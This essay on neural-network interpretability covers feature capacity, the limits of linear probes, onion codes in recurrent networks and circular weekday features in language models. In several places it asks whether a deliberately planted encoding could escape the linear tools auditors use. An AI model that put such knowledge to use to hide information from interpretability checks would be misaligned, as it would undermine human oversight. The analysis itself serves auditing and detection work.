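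GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. Packing a second number into each of its 768 dimensions and unpacking it once would take 27,648 neurons, three quarters of the total. Unpacking the same numbers again in another layer would take more. Packing could therefore be worthwhile only if the network carried the numbers through many layers before using them.

The code may also be hard to learn, because its steep ramps have to be in the right places and the packing and unpacking have to match. A half-formed version may bring little benefit, which would leave gradient descent no gradual path to the finished one.

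*Toy Models of Superposition* presents these points as intuitions and leaves open the possibility that nonlinear compression stays competitive in larger models. The neuron count applies only to this formula. A code that separates items by scale, as the onion codes in recurrent networks do, needs no rounding and might be much easier to learn. So the estimate is good evidence that packing by rounding should be rare, but weaker evidence about nonlinear codes in general.

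### Is there enough room for directions?

A network might have reason to accept these drawbacks if it ran out of directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* works out when that would happen. Suppose again that a network stores *m* features linearly and at most *k* are active at once. Linear readout, which uses an inner product to recover each feature to within a fixed error, needs at least about (*k*²/log *k*) · log(*m*/*k*) dimensions, and the *k*² log *m* mentioned earlier are enough. With an unrestricted decoder, on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough.

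The proof that *k*² log *m* dimensions suffice uses random vectors. In that many dimensions, every pair of them is so close to perpendicular that one active feature changes the reading of another by less than 1/*k* of the allowed error. At most *k* features are active, so their combined effect stays within the allowed error.

The proof of the lower bound uses a table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to detect its own feature. But the table's rank, which is the number of independent rows it has, is at most the number of dimensions, and when the rank is low, the other entries cannot all be small. Applying this to every large enough subset of the features gives so many interfering pairs that at least one probe must respond noticeably to 2*k* other features. At least *k* of these shift the probe's reading in the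 same direction, so an input containing exactly those *k* features causes too large an error.

For a million features, the two formulas for sufficient dimensions give the following sizes. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the comparison between the sizes is very informative.

| Features active at once | Dimensions with any decoder | Dimensions with linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 220 | 5,500 |
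| 100 | 920 | 138,000 |

The requirement for linear readout only doubles when the number of features grows from a million to a trillion, but it grows 25-fold when the number of features active at once rises from 20 to 100.

These figures assume the worst possible combination of features, which a network may not need to handle. If 100 features with random vectors are active in 4,096 dimensions, much of the interference cancels, and a typical reading is off by about 0.16, on a scale where a present feature counts as 1. That error is usually small enough to tell whether a feature is present. Linear readout may therefore work in ordinary language models well beyond the guaranteed range, with occasional mistakes.

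For sparse features, meaning those that are rarely active, this removes the most obvious motive for using other codes. But the theorems compare two ways of reading features that are stored linearly, so they do not measure what a network could gain by giving up linear storage as well. When most variables have a value at all times, sparsity does not help and the network quickly runs out of room. The packing code in *Toy Models of Superposition* had its advantage in this situation, where one dimension had to hold two numbers that always had a value. That comparison did not account for the number of neurons needed.

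The saving from nonlinear readout is also hard for a network to achieve. The classical decoder behind the smaller figures searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the given activation, which takes much more computation than one layer can do. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that adding a constant and an activation function to a linear probe, which is roughly what a single neuron computes, does not allow significantly more features.

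A feature also may not have a single direction, because the vector that stores it can differ from the vector that reads it. Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A probe along (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly, since its inner product with (1, 0) is 1 and with (1, 1) is 0. But adding the probe's vector to an activation would also lower the reading for "happy", which is the inner product with (0, 1), even though the storage is linear throughout. It is worth repeating the intervention with the storage vector before taking such a side effect as a sign of a nonlinear code.

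### What a successful linear probe leaves open

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can succeed on an untrained layer, so its success doesn't establish that training arranged the variable along a direction. Suppose the layer computes a large number of random nonlinear functions of its input. We can write any sufficiently smooth variable as a weighted average over all possible functions of this kind, and a large random sample gives nearly the same average. A linear probe can compute the sample average because it takes a weighted sum of the layer's outputs. The bound on the probe's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of functions.

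This guarantee applies in the limit of very wide layers, and the width needed depends on the variable. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports that a linear readout recovered a single input bit from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. But on OthelloGPT with random weights, linear probes got more than a quarter of the squares wrong. The guarantee is a good reason to run the random-network control, but it doesn't make every linear probe meaningless.

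Kutluozen and colleagues propose using a linear regression to predict the whole activation from the variables, the reverse of what a probe does. They call the share of the activation's variance that the regression explains *reverse predictivity*. Suppose an activation has 100 coordinates with equal variance, of which 2 encode the variables and 98 are uncorrelated with them. A linear probe then predicts the variables perfectly, but reverse predictivity is only 2%.

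They also check whether the activation's main directions of variation are linear functions of the variables, and whether a probe trained on one kind of input works on another. Low scores on these checks rule out a representation in which the variables dominate linearly, but high scores do not prove that there is one.

To see what training does to reverse predictivity, they ran a simulation with two hidden numbers drawn from a square. A fixed set of 256 random cosine waves scrambled the numbers, and a network that received only the waves learned to report the original numbers through a linear output. Some networks trained with *weight decay*, which shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every step. At a width of 1,024 the results were:

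| Network | Variance in the two numbers explained by a linear probe | Variance in the activation explained by the two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Untrained | 1.000 | about 0.2 |

The likely mechanism is weight decay, which penalizes large weights. If the numbers lie along a direction in which activations barely vary, the output needs large weights to read them, so weight decay pushes the numbers into directions with more variation.

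Without weight decay, a linear function of the two numbers left over a fifth of the activation's variance unexplained. The waves depend only on those numbers, so this remainder must depend on them nonlinearly. The numbers could be read out perfectly with a linear function, but the activation also contained nonlinear functions of them that did not affect the output. Training for a linear output was enough to make the numbers readable, but whether the linear part dominated the activation depended on weight decay, which many descriptions of a network would omit.

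The simulation does not show that weight decay prevents nonlinear codes, because a linear probe could read the numbers from all three networks. The weight decay was also strong, at 1 compared with 0.1 for GPT-3, and the networks had nothing to learn except the two numbers. A model with a broader task would benefit from representing many other things.

Pretrained vision models fall in between. Kutluozen and colleagues gave Meta's model DINOv3 cartoon scenes with known positions for all the people and animals. Linear probes explained 88% of the variance in the positions, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations, compared with 2% in an untrained copy. Among three sizes of DINOv3, positions were easiest to read from the largest model, but they explained the smallest share of the variance in its activations.

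A feature with a small share of the variance can still be important to the network. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks on 32 binary inputs to report both the value of one input and whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the copied input accounted for far more of the variance in the layer just before the output. Training on the harder answer first narrowed the gap without closing it. Reverse predictivity therefore partly reflects how difficult a feature was to compute and when the network learned it. An auditor should instead use interventions to determine which features a network relies on.

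### When to expect exceptions

A nonlinear code is most plausible where nothing has to read the variable linearly, as with the MLP output in the modular-division experiment. Attention weights may be another case, because a head computes them by multiplying readings from two positions, and Saurez and colleagues exclude this part of the head from their argument. A variable may also pass through several layers before anything has to read it linearly. Lampinen and colleagues' networks computed whether four inputs sum to an odd number. This is a larger version of the same-sign rule, so no linear probe could read it from the raw inputs, but it had to be linearly readable by the last hidden layer because the output step was linear. An auditor who probes early layers may therefore find a variable in nonlinear form only because the network has not finished computing it.

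A shortage of dimensions is a separate cause. It depends on how many variables are active together relative to the number of dimensions, not on the size of the model or the total number of features. Recurrent networks that have to remember a whole sequence in a single running state face this shortage, and researchers found onion codes in such networks. A transformer can keep separate activations for separate positions, which relieves much of the shortage, although a layer that compresses many variables into a few numbers would bring it back.

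The way a network uses the variables then affects whether a nonlinear code is worth the extra computation. A value that the network stores for a long time and uses once needs decoding only once. If many later layers use the value, or attention heads average it over several positions, a direction takes much less computation. Nonlinear codes should therefore be more likely for information that a network stores and rarely reads than for information that it uses constantly.

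Gaps in the training data may also matter. Jiang and colleagues give an example with three concepts in which training covers too few combinations of settled and open concepts. The step for one concept then points in a different direction depending on the value of another, so the concept has no single direction. Their simulations suggest this is uncommon, since concepts mostly still had a single direction when they left out some of the contexts.

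Lee and colleagues describe a related pattern in the language models GPT-J and OLMo. A single linear map took countries to their capitals, pairs that often occur together in training text, but no such map worked for rarer pairs such as companies and their chief executives. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each executive could still have a direction even if no linear map takes the company to it.

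*Toy Models of Superposition* proposed an experiment that would combine several of these conditions. It would train networks to reproduce random, uncorrelated numbers after passing them through a very narrow middle layer, with several layers on each side. The numbers would not be sparse, the middle layer would have too little room for them, and the decoder could be nonlinear. If the trained networks still represented the numbers as directions, the bias towards directions would have to be stronger than any of these arguments can establish.

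## Examining a nonlinear code that training found: onion codes in recurrent networks

Csordás and colleagues ran an experiment much like the one that *Toy Models of Superposition* had proposed. They trained recurrent networks to carry a list of random, unrelated symbols through one narrow state, without requiring any particular form of storage. The narrowest networks learned a code that linear tools could not read. Since nobody planted this code, the conditions under which it appeared are some of the best evidence on whether a planted code is realistic.

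### The task and the gates

Csordás and colleagues trained networks to read a sequence of one to nine random symbols from a set of 30, followed by a separator, and then output the same sequence. Training used a million such sequences and penalised only wrong outputs. There were five networks at each of six widths, where width is how many numbers the state contains. The networks repeated 95% of test sequences without a mistake at width 48, 97% at width 64, and practically all of them at widths from 128 to 1,024.

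These networks were *gated recurrent units* (GRUs). At each step, a GRU computes a proposed new state **u** from the latest symbol and the old state. It also computes a gate **z**, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the state, and uses it to mix old and new:

**h**_new = (1 − **z**) · **h**_old + **z** · **u**.

New content replaces the old where the gate is open (near 1), and the old content stays where the gate is closed (near 0). After the network reads the last symbol, the state is its only record of the sequence. During the output phase, the network also gets *feedback*, meaning that each symbol it produces becomes its next input.

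Suppose for simplicity that the proposed state depends only on the latest symbol. If the gate stayed at 0.6, the last symbol would have a weight of 0.6 in the final state, the one before it 0.24, and the one before that 0.096. The last symbol would dominate, which would suit a network that has to output the sequence backwards. To repeat the sequence forwards, the network needs the first symbol to dominate, so the gate has to close as the sequence goes on. With gate values of 1, 0.29, 0.10 and 0.04, four successive symbols end up with weights of about 0.62, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.04, each about 0.4 times the one before.

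Csordás and colleagues saw roughly this in a network of width 64, where all the gates closed gradually and in step. In a network of width 1,024, each gate closed sharply, and different gates closed at different points in the sequence. Each group of numbers therefore froze with a different symbol in it, so each position in the sequence had its own part of the state.

### Storing and peeling a sequence

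If all the gates close together, symbols in different positions share the same directions and differ only in scale. Take a ratio of 0.4, which Csordás and colleagues also used in a hand-built version of the code, and set the first weight to 1. The scales for four positions are then 1, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064. Let each symbol have its own vector at right angles to the others, which is possible even at width 48 because there are only 30 symbols. The sequence B, A, D, A becomes

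**b** + 0.4**a** + 0.16**d** + 0.064**a** = **b** + 0.464**a** + 0.16**d**.

The output step picks the symbol with the largest amount. Feedback then tells the network which symbol to subtract:

| Step | Amount of A | Amount of B | Amount of D | Output | Subtracted next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.464 | 1 | 0.16 | B | 1 × **b** |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0 | 0.16 | A | 0.4 × **a** |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0 | 0.16 | D | 0.16 × **d** |
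| 4 | 0.064 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.064 × **a** |

At the second step the network has to subtract 0.4 of **a** and leave the other 0.064, or it would lose the last symbol. So it needs to track how many symbols it has produced, as well as which one it produced most recently.

The ratio has to stay below one half for this to work on every sequence. The worst case is a sequence such as B, A, A, A, where the later symbols are all the same and their weights add up. With a ratio of 0.4, A's total is 0.624, less than B's weight of 1, so B still comes out first. With 0.6, A's total would be 1.176, and the network would wrongly start with A. For a long sequence with ratio γ, the later weights add up to nearly γ/(1 − γ), which is below 1 only if γ is below one half. When the later symbols all differ, any ratio below 1 is enough, so a network can use a ratio somewhat above one half if occasional mistakes on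 repeated symbols are acceptable.

The state in this example is a plain sum, so it meets Olah's condition that features combine by addition. It breaks the scaling condition because the length of a symbol's vector gives its position rather than how strongly the symbol is present. This also makes the state hard for a linear probe to read. Any linear readout that responds to A in third place responds 6.25 times as strongly to A in first place, because the two contributions are the same vector scaled by 0.16 and 1.

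The network does store a weighted count for each symbol linearly, such as 0.464 for A, but this number is useful only to someone who already knows the code and can split it into 0.4 and 0.064. Like *t* in the packing code, the count is a variable that nobody would name from the task alone. No direction encodes which symbol was third, which is what the task requires.

### Editing the state

Csordás and colleagues arrived at the onion code only after two linear hypotheses had failed on the narrow networks. The first was that each position had its own subspace. To test this, they swapped parts of the states for two sequences, as in the causal-abstraction tests above. The alignment map was a trained rotation, and each rotated coordinate was assigned to at most one position. A swap succeeded if the network output the corresponding mixture of the two sequences.

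They next supposed that the network stores pairs of neighbouring symbols. Pairs would be useful with feedback, because the network could look up the pair that starts with its latest output and produce the second member. This can't be the whole mechanism, since a repeated symbol starts more than one pair, but storing pairs is still linear.

The third hypothesis was the onion code. Here they learned one vector for each symbol and a scale for each position *j*,

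**s**_j = **g** · **γ**^j + **β** · *j* + **b**,

in which every term has its own learned value for each number in the state. To replace one symbol with another, they added the difference between the two symbols' vectors, multiplied by the scale for that position. The accuracies were:

| Width | Position subspaces | Pairs | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
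| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The test of position subspaces was harder than the other two because it swapped about half of the positions at once, while the others replaced a single symbol. This difference doesn't explain the result for the narrow networks, though, because if each position had its own subspace, the test for pairs would also succeed, and at widths 48 and 64 it failed almost completely.

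As a control, Csordás and colleagues disabled the exponential part of the scale by fixing γ and β at 1. Accuracy at width 64 fell from 0.87 to 0.21. As printed in the paper, the control still allows the scale to change by an equal amount at each position, so it shows that neither a constant scale nor a linear change is enough to reach the higher accuracy.

A successful onion edit does not by itself show that a network uses an onion code. In the last column of the table, at width 1,024, the edit worked 94% of the time, although every position there has its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it worked because the gates in all the networks start open and close in order, so exponential decay can imitate even a sharp closing fairly well. The formula also allows each number in the state to decay at its own rate. If the rates differ, the direction of a symbol's vector shifts with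 its position, and the edit is no longer restricted to a pure onion code. The code at width 64 can be identified because the onion edit works where both linear edits fail, in a network whose gates close together.

There is therefore also no sharp line between an onion code and a linear one. A state whose numbers all decay at one rate is a pure onion, and the more the rates differ, the closer the state comes to a linear code, which gives each position its own directions. Width 128 seems to lie in between. In their introduction, Csordás and colleagues count it among the widths with linear storage, but the test of position subspaces scored 0.01 there and the test of pairs only 0.54.

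The decision procedure above has a gap, because it counts editing a variable with a fixed vector as a sign that the variable has its own direction. In the worked example, adding 0.4(**c** − **a**) changes the second symbol from A to C whatever the other symbols are. The onion code would therefore pass that step, although a linear probe cannot read it. An auditor can detect this problem by comparing the vectors that edit different positions. If they are parallel and differ mainly in length, the positions share their directions.

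### What a probe would have reported

Csordás and colleagues trained several probes to recover the sequence from the final state of the networks of width 64. A linear probe scored 0.01 and an MLP probe 0.04. A probe built for the onion code scored 0.97. It predicts the first symbol, subtracts that symbol's vector at the appropriate scale, and repeats this for the following positions.

The ordinary probes could read more than their low scores suggest. The scores must count whole sequences, because guessing single symbols from a set of 30 would be right about 3% of the time. Csordás and colleagues kept training sequences out of the test set, and a million training sequences include nearly every possible sequence of up to three symbols, so almost all test sequences had four symbols or more. If errors at different positions were independent, a probe that read 40% of symbols correctly would get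 only about 1% of whole sequences right. In a pure onion code, a linear probe can read the first symbol perfectly, so an auditor interested only in that symbol might never notice anything unusual.

The MLP probe probably failed because the decoding is sequential. To reach the ninth symbol, a decoder has to identify and remove the other eight one at a time, and a network with a single hidden layer can't easily do that many steps in sequence. A GRU decoder that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on the same states recovered 98% of sequences with feedback, but 25% without it. They conclude that a decoder without feedback cannot read an onion code. That seems too strong, since 25% is well above zero and a deep enough decoder could do the subtractions internally. Still, the only decoders that read the code reliably were designed for it or worked step by step.

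Under the decision procedure above, the result is inconclusive if a linear probe fails and then an MLP probe fails too. Csordás and colleagues could go further because the networks repeated the sequences correctly, so the information had to be in the state. They then looked at the gates, which suggested what kind of decoder to build. Someone auditing a language model for a hidden variable often has no such evidence that the information is present, because the model's behavior may not reveal it.

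### Taking away the feedback

The state of a width-64 network has to distinguish 30 symbols in each of 9 positions, or 270 combinations. (Csordás and colleagues give 300, which would take ten positions, but the difference does not affect their argument.) They argue that the network learns an onion code because its state lacks room for that many directions. An onion code needs only 30 directions at several scales.

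Their own control shows that this explanation is incomplete. They trained new networks on the same task without feedback, so that during the output phase each network received only a blank padding symbol. At width 64 the two versions compare as follows:

| Measure at width 64 | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated correctly | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.89 |
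| MLP probe | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Onion probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Edit of position subspaces | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Edit of pairs | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Onion edit | 0.87 | 0.41 |

Without feedback, the networks solved the task slightly better, and a linear probe could decode most sequences in full. Their state was just as narrow and had to hold just as much, so a narrow state alone does not produce the onion code. Training produced it when the state was narrow and the network could also use its own output to remove one symbol at a time.

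The comparison also suggests that the linear edits didn't fail on narrow networks because of a flaw in the method, since the edit of pairs works at this width once the feedback is gone. It also shows that a high score from a purpose-built probe doesn't identify the code, since the onion probe scores 0.96 on networks whose storage is largely linear. The probe may score this high partly because it contains a small nonlinear network, which picks the symbol at each step and need not rely on scale. The onion edit separates the two kinds of network much better than the onion probe does, although 0.41 is far from zero.

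A rough count shows that a linear code can fit in a network of width 64, since giving 7 dimensions to each of the 9 positions uses 63. Thirty symbols cannot all be at right angles in 7 dimensions, but the output step only needs the correct symbol to have the highest score. Two dimensions would be enough in principle, with the 30 symbols spaced evenly around a circle, but the correct symbol would then beat its neighbours by only about 2%, so a linear code this narrow would have little margin for error.

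Networks of width 48 may not have this margin. Those without feedback repeated only 88% of sequences on average, with large differences between runs, while those with feedback repeated 95%. In the networks without feedback, the linear probe scored 0.31 and none of the three edits worked well, so it isn't clear what these networks had learned. At this width, the onion code may have been an advantage rather than one of two equally good solutions.

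Feedback probably favours the code because it makes peeling easier by giving the network exactly the symbol it has to subtract. Without feedback, the network would have to work out that symbol again inside the state. But feedback alone did not produce the code, since the networks of width 512 and 1,024 also had feedback and gave each position its own subspace. The experiment varied width and feedback but used only one task, one number of symbols and one maximum length, so we can't tell from it at what width the change would come for longer or shorter lists.

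### Precision and order of access

Storage by scale has a limit that storage by direction does not, because later symbols become very small. With a ratio of 0.4, the ninth symbol has a scale of about 0.0007. The 16-bit format bf16, common in machine learning, represents numbers just below 1 in steps of about 0.004. Wherever the first symbol contributes nearly 1 to a number in the state, rounding that number to bf16 would erase the ninth symbol.

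Csordás and colleagues nevertheless found that their networks learned the code easily in bf16. They suggest that many redundant numbers in the state act as an ensemble, so that information lost from one remains in others. It would also help if the numbers decayed at different rates. They do not determine how many symbols an onion code can hold, and sequences of nine do not test the limit very hard.

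The need to read symbols in a fixed order limits the code more than precision does. A decoder must remove the four larger symbols before it can read the fifth, and an early mistake spoils everything after it. If the network in the worked example wrongly started with A, it would subtract **a** at full scale and leave **b** in place, which would still hide the smaller symbols. Csordás and colleagues accept that the code suits a sequence the network needs in order or in reverse order, and that it cannot serve as general storage. They are also unsure whether it would be useful in more complex, realistic tasks.

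This matters for the comparison with planted encodings because a network could plausibly learn an onion code for a list it works through once, but is much less likely to learn one for a single fact it has to retrieve at unpredictable moments. Other items stored at larger magnitudes would usually obscure that fact.

### Do other networks learn it?

Csordás and colleagues found the code only in small GRUs, but they argue that it might still be relevant to larger models. A large language model represents an enormous number of features in comparatively small activations, so it may be under similar pressure to compress. They expect onion codes in other gated recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, and think they are possible in transformers and state-space models, but they tested none of these.

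The argument from compression is weaker than it sounds. The paper's control shows that a small hidden state is not enough to produce an onion code, and the capacity results above show that directions can represent many features when few are active at once. A language model does have the feedback, since it receives its own output as input. But a transformer can also read the activations for every earlier word, so it has less need to store an ordered list in a single one.

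No one seems to have replicated the result as of late 2026. In their September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues cite only the original GRU experiment for onion codes.

The closest later experiment is by Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They trained GRUs, LSTMs and plain recurrent networks without gates to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols from a set of 20. All the networks had a width of 256, so each of the 120 combinations of symbol and position could have had a direction at right angles to all the others. Every network solved its task perfectly. Linear probes for the symbol at each position had these accuracies, in percent:

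| Network and task | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, copying | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| GRU, reversing | 58.7 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 |
| LSTM, copying | 100 | 97.8 | 91.1 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 96.2 |
| LSTM, reversing | 65.9 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 87.1 | 98.9 | 100 |

With few exceptions, probes on the gated networks most easily read the symbols that the network must output first, which are at the start of the sequence in copying and at the end in reversing. An onion code would produce the same pattern, because the symbol due next has the largest scale. The networks without gates didn't show this pattern, and probes on them were at least 99.8% accurate at every position. The gated networks may therefore have layered their symbols by scale to some degree, even with plenty of capacity.

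That is only a suggestion. Zhang and McCoy did not inspect the gates or try an onion edit. They also trained each probe for just five passes over the data. Gradient descent learns slowly from small contributions, so some of the low accuracies might have risen with more training. If so, the later symbols did have usable directions but produced weak signals.

Zhang and McCoy's main proposal is that networks store structured information by *filler-role binding*. Each symbol has a vector (the filler) and each position has another (the role). The network multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role, adds the results for all positions, and applies a linear map. When given states built from this formula, the networks' own decoders produced the right output 99.97% of the time on average. Zhang and McCoy argue that the scheme can also capture the kind of structure Csordás and colleagues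 described.

The formula correctly describes how the state is formed in an onion code, which is the special case where each role is a single number, such as 1, 0.4 or 0.16. But a linear map can read a symbol back out only if the roles are linearly independent, and two single numbers never are, because one is always a multiple of the other. A good fit to the formula is therefore compatible with both linear storage and an onion code. To tell them apart, researchers would have to examine the fitted roles or repeat the experiment with narrower networks, and Zhang and McCoy did neither.

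Recurrent networks can also keep items apart by rotating their state. *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs* (Sharma, 2025) studied a different memory task, in which small networks had to reproduce a stream of numbers after a fixed delay while new numbers kept arriving. In a linear recurrent network, the same matrix multiplies the state at every step. For a state of two numbers, Sharma found that the best matrix rotates the state and shrinks it a little, so each item spirals towards the origin and its direction depends on its age. Sharma also constructed a nonlinear recurrence and proved that it represents items linearly when non-zero inputs are extremely rare.

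*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review that covers later work on the same task, reports that when several streams competed for a state of two numbers, the networks tended either to keep a stream at every age the task required or to drop it altogether. A severe shortage of space therefore led to forgetting rather than a nonlinear code. This fits the evidence that feedback matters, because the delay task has none. The comparison is loose, though, because these networks could lower their average error by dropping some inputs, and many of them had no gate.

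Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly with state-space models in mind, and Mamba, the best-known of these, has a suitable gate. A low gate value discounts the new token and preserves the existing state, much as in a GRU (*Beyond State Capacity*, 2026). But Mamba computes the gate from the current token's representation, whereas a GRU also uses its running state, which can carry information about position in the sequence. Mamba would have to get this information from earlier layers of the network. Its memory is also usually ordered the opposite way from what the GRUs learned. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites a finding that a token's influence decays exponentially with distance, so the most recent token would form the largest layer of the onion.

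None of the available studies of Mamba tests directly for an onion code. *LaTIM* (2025) includes a copying task, but it measures how much each input token affects each output, which would look much the same under either form of storage. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) trained models to return the value paired with a given key. Projecting the state onto the vocabulary recovered the stored pairs, though the state had looked uninterpretable at first. This is evidence that the models stored items in a way that allows separate access to each. But the task requires such access, because which key will come up cannot be predicted, so an onion code would be a poor solution in any architecture.

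*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) used a lens, a method for translating internal states into words, to read intermediate concepts from the recurrent states of Mamba models. Some of what these states contain can therefore be read without peeling, which supports the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis for them. The result does not show how a narrow Mamba model would store a list if its only task were to repeat that list in order.

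## Examining circular features in language models

Circular features are the best-known case of language models storing something in a form more complex than a single direction. They appear in large pretrained models, whereas researchers have found onion codes only in small recurrent networks. Circles would therefore be a stronger precedent than onion codes for a planted code that linear tools miss, if linear tools do in fact miss circles.

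### Finding the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues searched for features that need two dimensions without choosing the features beforehand. They started from sparse autoencoders, whose training penalizes every dictionary direction they use. If a network places the days of the week on a circle, a dictionary with only two directions for that plane would have to use both for most days. The autoencoder can reduce the penalty by learning many directions spaced around the circle and using one or two at a time. Neighbouring directions are then similar, so grouping similar dictionary directions should reveal the circle.

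They divided a dictionary of features for GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups and rebuilt the activations from each group alone. Then they scored each cloud of points on two measures of irreducibility. The *separability index* is how much one coordinate reveals about the other, under the rotation that minimizes this amount. The *mixture index* is the largest share of inputs for which some fixed combination of the coordinates is close to zero. An irreducible feature scores high on the first and low on the second. Ranked on both measures together, the groups for days of the week, years of the 20th century and months came 9th, 15th and 28th. All three formed circles in the right order. In a similar search of Mistral 7B, they also found circles for days and months.

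The distance from the centre varied with how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone than a circle, as Olah's scaling condition requires. The search found few other interpretable features, and Engels and colleagues could not tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them. We can therefore infer little from the search about what proportion of features are multidimensional.

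### Seven points in a plane

Suppose a network places Monday at angle 0 on a circle of radius 1 and each later day 51.4 degrees further around. The first two columns of numbers below are each day's coordinates. The last column is the best linear estimate of the day's number, counting Monday as 1 and Sunday as 7.

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Linear estimate of day number |
|---|---|---|---|
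| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.8 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | 4.0 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | 5.8 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | 6.2 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 5.0 |

The two coordinates together identify the day, so they contain the whole feature. A linear probe for Monday only needs to test whether the first coordinate is above 0.8, since the next highest value is 0.62. A probe for any other day works equally well if it points towards that day.

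No single direction gives the order of the days, because the projection onto any direction rises over one half of the circle and falls over the other. The best linear estimate explains 66% of the variance in the day's number, but it puts Monday after Wednesday. An auditor who tried only this regression might suspect a nonlinear code, but two linear regressions, one for the cosine of the day's angle and one for the sine, would recover every day exactly.

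Editing the feature works similarly. Adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday turns Monday into Tuesday without changing features that lie outside the plane. But the vector from Tuesday to Wednesday points in a different direction, and the seven steps around the circle add up to zero, so no fixed vector moves every day forward by one. A fixed matrix can, because the shift is a rotation.

A linear probe that sees only this plane also cannot pick out every group of days. A straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the rest because they are neighbours, but it cannot separate Monday and Thursday from the rest. In real models, though, the average activations for the seven days generally span six dimensions, where a linear probe can separate any group from the rest if noise does not drown out the dimensions along which the averages vary less.

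### Reading the day and doing the sum

To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 has both circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have a circle without being able to do the arithmetic we might expect it to be used for.

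For the two larger models, they trained a linear map from the activation's main directions of variation, at the day's position in the text, to the cosine and sine of the day's angle on the circle. They then moved the activation to a different day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer's score averaged 2.58 above the old answer's, which makes the new answer about 13 times as probable.

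The plane from the sparse autoencoder did slightly worse at layer 8, with a difference of 2.01, but it still achieved 2.32 at layer 6, where the map trained on layer 8 had almost no effect. A probe trained on a few dozen prompts can therefore fit one layer closely and miss the plane that is more stable across layers.

These edits show that the models read the day from the circle, but they don't show that the models add by rotating it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B, adds the months as ordinary numbers instead. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 into February. At the end of the prompt, the answer had begun to form by layer 18, but they could not reliably detect a circle of months there until layers 22 to 25. When they copied the model's representation of the sum from the prompt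 "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The circle stores the month mentioned in the question, and the model uses its general machinery for addition to work out the answer.

### A ring or seven spokes?

If the angle on the circle represents time, points between Monday and Tuesday should represent times between those days. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday.

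In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along the curve shifted the model's answer smoothly through neighbouring days, while moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that are not neighbours. In the seven-point example, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day stands out clearly.

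In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested directly whether the stretches between the days carry meaning. They moved activations around a curve of the same kind, but at layer 2, and measured how strongly small movements affected layer 28. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. A step along the ring had about 3.7 times as much effect between days as at a day in Llama 3.1 8B, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. The low-sensitivity regions extended outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

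They then looked for inputs that might fill the gaps between days. In prompts that gave a clock time and a day, the time shifted the angle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lay 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model represented the hour, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute at most. An equally large move along a separate direction for "late" and "early" changed it by one to two hours.

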